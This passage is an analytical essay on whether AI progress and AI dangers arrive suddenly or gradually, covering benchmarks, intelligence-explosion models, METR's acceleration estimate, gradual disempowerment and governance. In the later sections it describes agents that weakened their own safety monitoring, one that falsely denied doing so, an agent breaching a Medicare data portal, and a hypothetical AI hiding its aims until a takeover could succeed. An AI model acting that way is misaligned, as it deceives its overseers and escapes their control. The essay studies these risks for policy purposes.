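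Real tasks are more complicated than the calculation assumes. A system that detects its own mistakes can still finish the task, while one that misinterprets the instructions may get every later step wrong. The calculation shows that smooth improvement can produce a steep rise in success, but some steep rises may have other causes.

Users also need different levels of reliability, so they will disagree about when the change came. If a system is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, one that completes half of all 12-hour tasks reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes. If the length of tasks it can complete at a given reliability doubles every seven months, it would take about three and a half years to reach 99 percent on 12-hour tasks. A programmer who can discard bad attempts might call the system revolutionary years before a hospital could use it unsupervised.

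The difficulty of the task also affects how sudden progress looks. Mantell and Stewart describe tests on the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 percent of attempts at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent. At the hardest setting Astra won only 17 percent, compared with an estimated 85 percent for top human players. A chart of the basic setting alone would show a problem that AI had suddenly solved, even though AI was still far behind top players at the hardest setting.

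An employer who asks only whether AI can do a whole job may see no progress for years. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's index. If a later model passes, the change could seem sudden to managers even if each earlier model had come a little closer.

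A measure can jump when a technology crosses a threshold, even if the underlying abilities improve smoothly. Grace's best example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not compete with ships on that route until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight roughly quadrupled the record speed for the crossing. The jump was real, since passengers could cross much faster than before, but someone who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen it coming.

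### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers argued about a similar question a few years ago. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it. On some arithmetic problems, small models did hardly better than chance, but accuracy rose steeply above a certain size. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

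Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives credit only when every digit is correct, a model with four correct digits gets the same score as a model with none. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict measure.

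The reply largely settled that a steep curve on an all-or-nothing test is weak evidence of a jump inside the model. It did not show that real jumps never happen, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that it did. All-or-nothing tests still matter because some uses require a fully correct answer. An accountant, for example, has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five, so a smooth improvement in per-digit accuracy can cause an abrupt change in what people use AI for.

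Both papers compared small models with large ones rather than this year's models with last year's. An ability could appear abruptly as models grow and still spread slowly through the economy. It could also improve smoothly with size but surprise people because a company made its next model a hundred times larger.

### From under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months

Scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 have had one of the steepest recent rises. The benchmark is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets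 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

This cannot count as a break from trend under AI Impacts' method, which requires at least two earlier results, because the test did not exist before March. Its designers had also built it around things that models could not do at the time. Scores on a new test of this kind will almost always start near zero, so any later progress will look dramatic.

The result also depends heavily on the setup, meaning the software and instructions that connect a model to the test. The same model scored 100 percent, about 30 points higher, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported 99.9 percent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Someone careless could chart that figure before the 70.3 percent, which would make AI appear to be getting worse.

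A test's format can make gradual improvement look steeper. A player who hasn't worked out the goal of a puzzle can make little progress, even if it understands the controls well. A model could therefore get much better at exploring before its score rose, like the 50-step system, which improved for months before it finished many tasks.

General ability was also rising quickly. Between March and November the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 15 points, compared with the 10 that the earlier trend implied. So the rise on ARC-AGI-3 most likely reflects a fast trend, somewhat faster than before, which the test magnifies. But the index is an average, so exploration alone could still have improved suddenly. Researchers could check by running every major model from those eight months on the same setup and giving partial credit for what each one discovered.

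Once models score near the top of a test, it can no longer measure progress, whether smooth or sudden. OpenAI reported on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a security test. A later model could be slightly better or far better and still get almost the same scores.

### Proofs that arrive all at once

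Mathematical proofs have the strictest scoring. An argument with one gap in a thousand steps is not yet a proof, so a problem stays open until someone completes the proof.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the version written for a computer to check. By mid-November OpenAI had still not released the 1,147-page written proof.

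To almost everyone outside OpenAI, AI seemed to gain the ability to solve such a problem in a single day. People inside the company could have seen months of partial results and failed attempts. Both groups would be accurately describing what they saw, but only the insiders could have plotted the progress over time.

Computer checking can also bring such a moment forward, because it lets a company use a system that usually fails. Suppose a system has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

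1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

A proof checker can discard failed attempts, so the company needs only one success. The date of the breakthrough then depends on both the model's ability and the number of attempts the company pays for. Making many attempts doesn't work for a task such as running a power station, where nobody can discard the bad ones.

Famous results are also a biased sample. Newspapers report the first proof of a great conjecture but seldom the lesser results that came before it, so readers miss the gradual progress that led to it. A fair test would take a large set of open problems, rank them by difficulty in advance and record which ones AI solved each month. If the solved problems became steadily harder, the famous proofs would be part of a gradual trend.

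A great proof can still have sudden consequences. For example, if AI found a fast way to break a widely used encryption method, that method would become unsafe that day, even if the AI had acquired the necessary skill gradually.

### What people outside the companies can see

Outsiders can follow the physical side of AI fairly well, because data centres and chips are hard to hide. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity being added doubles every nine months. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth of AI's capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan added that public estimates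 of the computing power used were typically too high.

If Kaplan is right, an observer who only counts chips misses the main cause of progress. A better training method needs no new building, so a company could make a large advance without visible preparation. But Kaplan's account doesn't show that algorithms improve in large jumps, since hundreds of small improvements could add up to the same total, as Hanson expected in his debate with Yudkowsky. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so hardware still affects how fast algorithms improve.

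Release dates make progress look more step-like than it is. Suppose a company's best internal model steadily gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index. If the company releases a model every four months, the public sees a jump of nearly five points each time and no change in between. In an extreme case, GPT-4 kept the highest score on the index for almost a year, from March 2023 to February 2024, a run that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. Someone who followed only public models during that time could easily have concluded that progress had stopped.

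Even the release date is ambiguous, because companies often give selected customers early access. AINews (2026) reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in late June, while Epoch's table lists its release date as 9 July. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it publicly on 13 October. A two-week difference has little effect on a yearly trend, but it matters when people are arguing about what a model did this month.

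Some models do important work before any release. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR also had access to information about models that the public could not use. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR's figure for the recent trend was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

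A change in release habits can therefore look like a change in the pace of research. If a company normally waits six months before releasing a model and then cuts the delay to two, the public gets four extra months of progress at once. At 14 points a year, that is almost five points on the index, and Fable 5.2 exceeded the trend by six. The scores would look much the same whether or not this happened. Longer delays would make progress look slower and could hide a real acceleration until the next release. Companies could settle the question by publishing the date an internal model first reached each score, even if they kept the model private.

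## Whether smooth progress would mean gradual harm

Even if AI companies published every internal score and the scores formed a perfectly smooth line, nobody could tell from the line alone how AI would do harm. The line could become so steep that people had no time to react. It could also rise slowly while an AI system hid its aims, or while people gradually handed over control of their institutions to AI.

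### How AI could speed up its own improvement

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, presents a modern version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. It argues that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, better software could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even without new chips.

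Whether this would happen depends largely on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI ability people get from a given amount of computing power, and cumulative research effort is all the research anyone has done so far.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does is proportional to software efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each new doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

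2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. At *r* = 1.2 this is 0.89, so progress speeds up. At *r* = 0.8 it is 1.19, so progress slows down. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months.

| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
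| 0.8 | 3 months | 6 months | 14 months | 74 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With *r* at 1.2, they take a little over a year and a half, but progress never jumps, because each doubling is only slightly faster than the last.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), also of Forethought, estimated that *r* would be about 1.2 when AI takes over the research, but thought it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6, about 40 percent less time. They gave about a 60 percent chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten years of it.

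These are informed guesses. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of past software progress depend on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

### What could slow the process down

The calculation above leaves out experiments. Researchers have to run experiments on chips to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers with no chips for experiments might achieve little.

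Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated how much this matters. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 26 percent. This cuts the effective value of *r* to about a third of what it was, which is below 1, so the explosion does not sustain itself.

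However, nobody knows how far clever researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the staff numbers, wages and computing costs of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. More labour can largely make up for scarce computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

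Their two models produced opposite results. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but about zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, but the largest models grew so quickly that each full-sized experiment became more expensive.

The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

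Even a real bottleneck might not prevent a sudden change. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard economic formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Even at that speed, a year of progress would take about 12 days.

People could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. If people still had to do 5 percent of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most 20 times as fast.

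Others expect a shortage of data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the researcher Tom Reed says that AI needs real-world data to master research, because designing experiments and judging which ideas are promising take experience. Forethought replies that software progress by definition means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data. That answers the claim that progress must run out of data, but AI still has to learn research skills before it can do the research.

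### How much AI is already speeding up research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculated how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They found that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimated that the actual figure has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

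At 14 points a year, a gain of 9 percent per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, and a gain of 15 percent per point would make it about 7 times as productive. So a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still have a large effect. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the effect of each point had been growing, and they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

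METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two months later. A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

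The estimate is less certain than this interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It may not apply to messier work with no clear right answer. Outsiders can't properly check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

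The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's findings to estimate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Attributing 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to AI gives roughly the same figure. The estimate put the real world five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November.

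They then projected the trend forward in several ways, such as extrapolating "research taste" (the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running) or the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated. Most of their simple methods predicted that AI would be able to replace the best human researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company.

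Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Training a model with more computing power also improves it, so software gains have to come two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and if the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic employees have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, though people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

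Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI caused less of the acceleration than it might seem. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, so AI alone would account for a speed-up of less than about 1.45 times. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration also depends partly on buying chips, which takes time and is hard to hide.

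Some people who once argued for a slow takeoff now worry about a very short one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's earlier view was that weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones arrived. The two views are compatible if the weaker systems come only a little earlier.

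There is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company. It is much less certain whether this speedup will sustain itself, because that depends on bottlenecks that nobody has measured well.

### How steady progress could end in a sudden disaster

A sudden disaster doesn't require fast progress. Suppose an AI system has aims its owners don't share, and its ability grows steadily, raising its chance of taking over from zero by two percentage points a month. If it behaves well until that chance reaches 80 percent, people would see nothing wrong for forty months, and then the system would try to take over.

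For this to happen, the system would have to judge its chances well, hide its aims from every test for years, and stay in use that long. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model that expected a successor with different aims might act early, despite poor odds. If many systems had hidden aims, some would probably act at the wrong time and reveal those aims.

Power can also change hands suddenly without any deception. A shareholder who buys 1 percent of a company's voting shares each month gains control in the month she passes 50 percent. Similarly, people can recover from a dangerous AI system as long as they can switch it off and run essential services without it. Each service they hand over to it makes this a little harder, until one day they can no longer do it.

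Control over a society is less clear-cut than control over a company. Courts, armies, banks and public opinion can work against one another, so people who lose influence over one may still use another to get it back. Recovery may remain difficult but possible for a long time, with no single point of no return.

### How people could lose control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to seize it.

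They start with why institutions serve people at all. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore them for long.

AI could remove companies' and governments' dependence on people. If it becomes cheaper and better than people at most kinds of work, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't, and governments that keep human officials may fall behind their rivals. Each replacement can be sensible for whoever makes it. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, people lose their bargaining power as workers and much of their influence as customers.

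A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial parallel, since their rulers can often fund the state without taxing the public much. A government funded by AI companies could also use AI to police protests, so it would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

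Culture could change in a similar way. AI systems would write more of the news, make more of the entertainment and provide more of the companionship. Ideas might spread because they suit these systems, even if those ideas are bad for the people who absorb them.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying against limits on it, and a public that gets its news from AI may see no reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and leave people unable to meet even their basic needs, which would be an existential catastrophe without a decisive event.

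The most obvious objection is that if AI systems do what their users want, citizens could ask them to explain what is happening and help organise resistance. Kulveit and colleagues argue that obedience to individual users is not enough, because the pressure comes from competition. Every manager can have a perfectly loyal AI system and still use it to replace staff because their competitors are doing the same.

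People may also keep power without working. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work, but politicians compete for their votes, and laws protect their savings. Economic usefulness therefore isn't the only source of influence. But today's pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, so these protections might not last in a society where almost nobody worked.

Kulveit and colleagues also give no reliable estimate of how far the process they describe has gone or how likely it is to finish. And if AI research speeds up as much as Lifland and colleagues expect, a much faster crisis may come before a slow loss of influence can happen.

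### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change, but are much more optimistic about it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge.

Their argument depends on separating several steps that public discussion often merges. Researchers invent a better method, companies turn it into products, people and organisations start using them, and finally those organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. When a model scores well on a test, only the first step is complete.

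The later steps are slow because they depend on people and institutions. Factories, for example, gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners rearranged whole buildings to give each machine its own motor, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, because regulators and users will demand evidence that it is reliable.

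They also distinguish ability from power. A system can be very capable and still have little power if people limit what it can access. They expect much human work to shift towards controlling AI, using familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. In their view, the more realistic dangers build up over time and include growing inequality, concentration of power and damage to public trust.

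This account has a good deal of historical support where people have to reorganise their work, but it applies less well inside AI companies. Researchers there can start using a new model to write code without a regulator's approval, and months before the public has access. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) reports that some observers regard even this as a mundane extension of existing tools. METR's findings make that view harder to hold, at least in Anthropic's case.

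Harm can also spread faster than benefits. Thousands of hospitals have to change what they do for AI to improve health care, but a single group of attackers using AI well could cause a serious cyberattack. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI too, and they want governments to make society more resilient instead of trying to restrict AI to a few trusted companies. Resilience works well for attacks that people can survive and learn from, but it would be of little use after a disaster that left nobody able to recover.

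Many readers would call both *AI as Normal Technology* and *Gradual Disempowerment* gradual accounts, but they differ on whether slow change leaves people in control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to use the time to adapt, while Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to stop serving people as they adapt.

### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely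 unacceptable".

As a group, these cases fit accumulation best, since they were separate failures over several months and none was a catastrophe. Months of silence about a breach also make a pattern harder to notice.

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases, more relevant to a takeover, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A system hiding its aims would have reason to weaken monitoring, but so might one that was only trying too hard to finish a task.

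The following day, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

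This was sudden for the people who ran the websites, but the danger had built up over many years as so many sites came to depend on the same software. The outcome gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since researchers used AI to find the flaws and developers released fixes before anyone reported mass attacks.

The cryptographic findings come closest to a sudden change. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both also brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards, to the first half of 2027.

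So far the findings have not led to any reported harm, and the companies told the US government before they told the public. Two companies also made such discoveries separately, which fits Hanson's picture of several projects advancing together better than Yudkowsky's picture of one racing ahead.

None of this can settle what form a catastrophe would take, because people who expect a sudden catastrophe and people who expect an accumulative one both expect smaller incidents first. Suppose the chance of a year like 2026 was 90 percent if the real danger is accumulative and 80 percent if it is sudden. The Bayes factor would be 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

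The record is also incomplete. It contains only failures that people noticed and decided to publish, so it would miss a system that was successfully hiding its aims. It would also miss a slow loss of influence, which produces no incident to report. The number 19 is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how many tasks the agents did and on which failures OpenAI chose to disclose.

### What each kind of danger requires from governments

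A danger that leaves no time to respond requires preparation. Forethought recommends that companies put strong safeguards in place before they automate AI research and watch for early signs of an intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Tadepalli's analysis supports limiting the computing power that companies use for research, though this would be much less effective if software could improve without more experiments.

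A danger that builds up slowly requires long-term monitoring, and governments have to know what to measure. For gradual disempowerment, they could track how much national income goes to workers, how often officials overrule AI recommendations, and whether essential services can still run without AI.

| Danger | What governments need beforehand | What they need to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | An agreed point at which companies stop, with the power to enforce it | How much AI speeds up AI research |
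| Hidden aims | Limits on what AI systems can access, and tested ways to shut them down | Attempts to deceive people or weaken monitoring |
| Gradual disempowerment | Legal protection for human decision-making, and working alternatives to AI | People's share of income and their influence over decisions |
| Cyberattacks and accidents | Backups, and the ability to repair software quickly | Incidents and near misses |

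Every row needs both emergency planning and monitoring. An emergency plan is of little use if nobody knows when to start it. Monitoring can fail if nobody has decided how to act on the results, as happened in many of the creeping crises that Boin and colleagues describe. In the payments disaster, a regulator could have counted every closed settlement office for eleven years and still had no way to pay wages on the Tuesday.

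Anthropic's own rules show how difficult it is to combine the two. The company meets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. A threshold is much more useful if an outside body measures it and has the authority to say when a company has reached it.

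Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share without giving away much, such as how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If companies reported these figures every month, outsiders could see an acceleration while there was still time to act on it.

Some precautions against a sudden AI takeover could make gradual disempowerment more likely. Restricting the most advanced AI to two or three closely supervised companies might reduce the risk of a takeover, because there would be fewer systems to watch. But it would also give those companies and their governments more power over everyone else, which is one of the conditions that could lead to gradual disempowerment. A government that chose this approach would need to limit the companies' power from the start, for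 example with independent courts and a licence that expires unless the legislature renews it.
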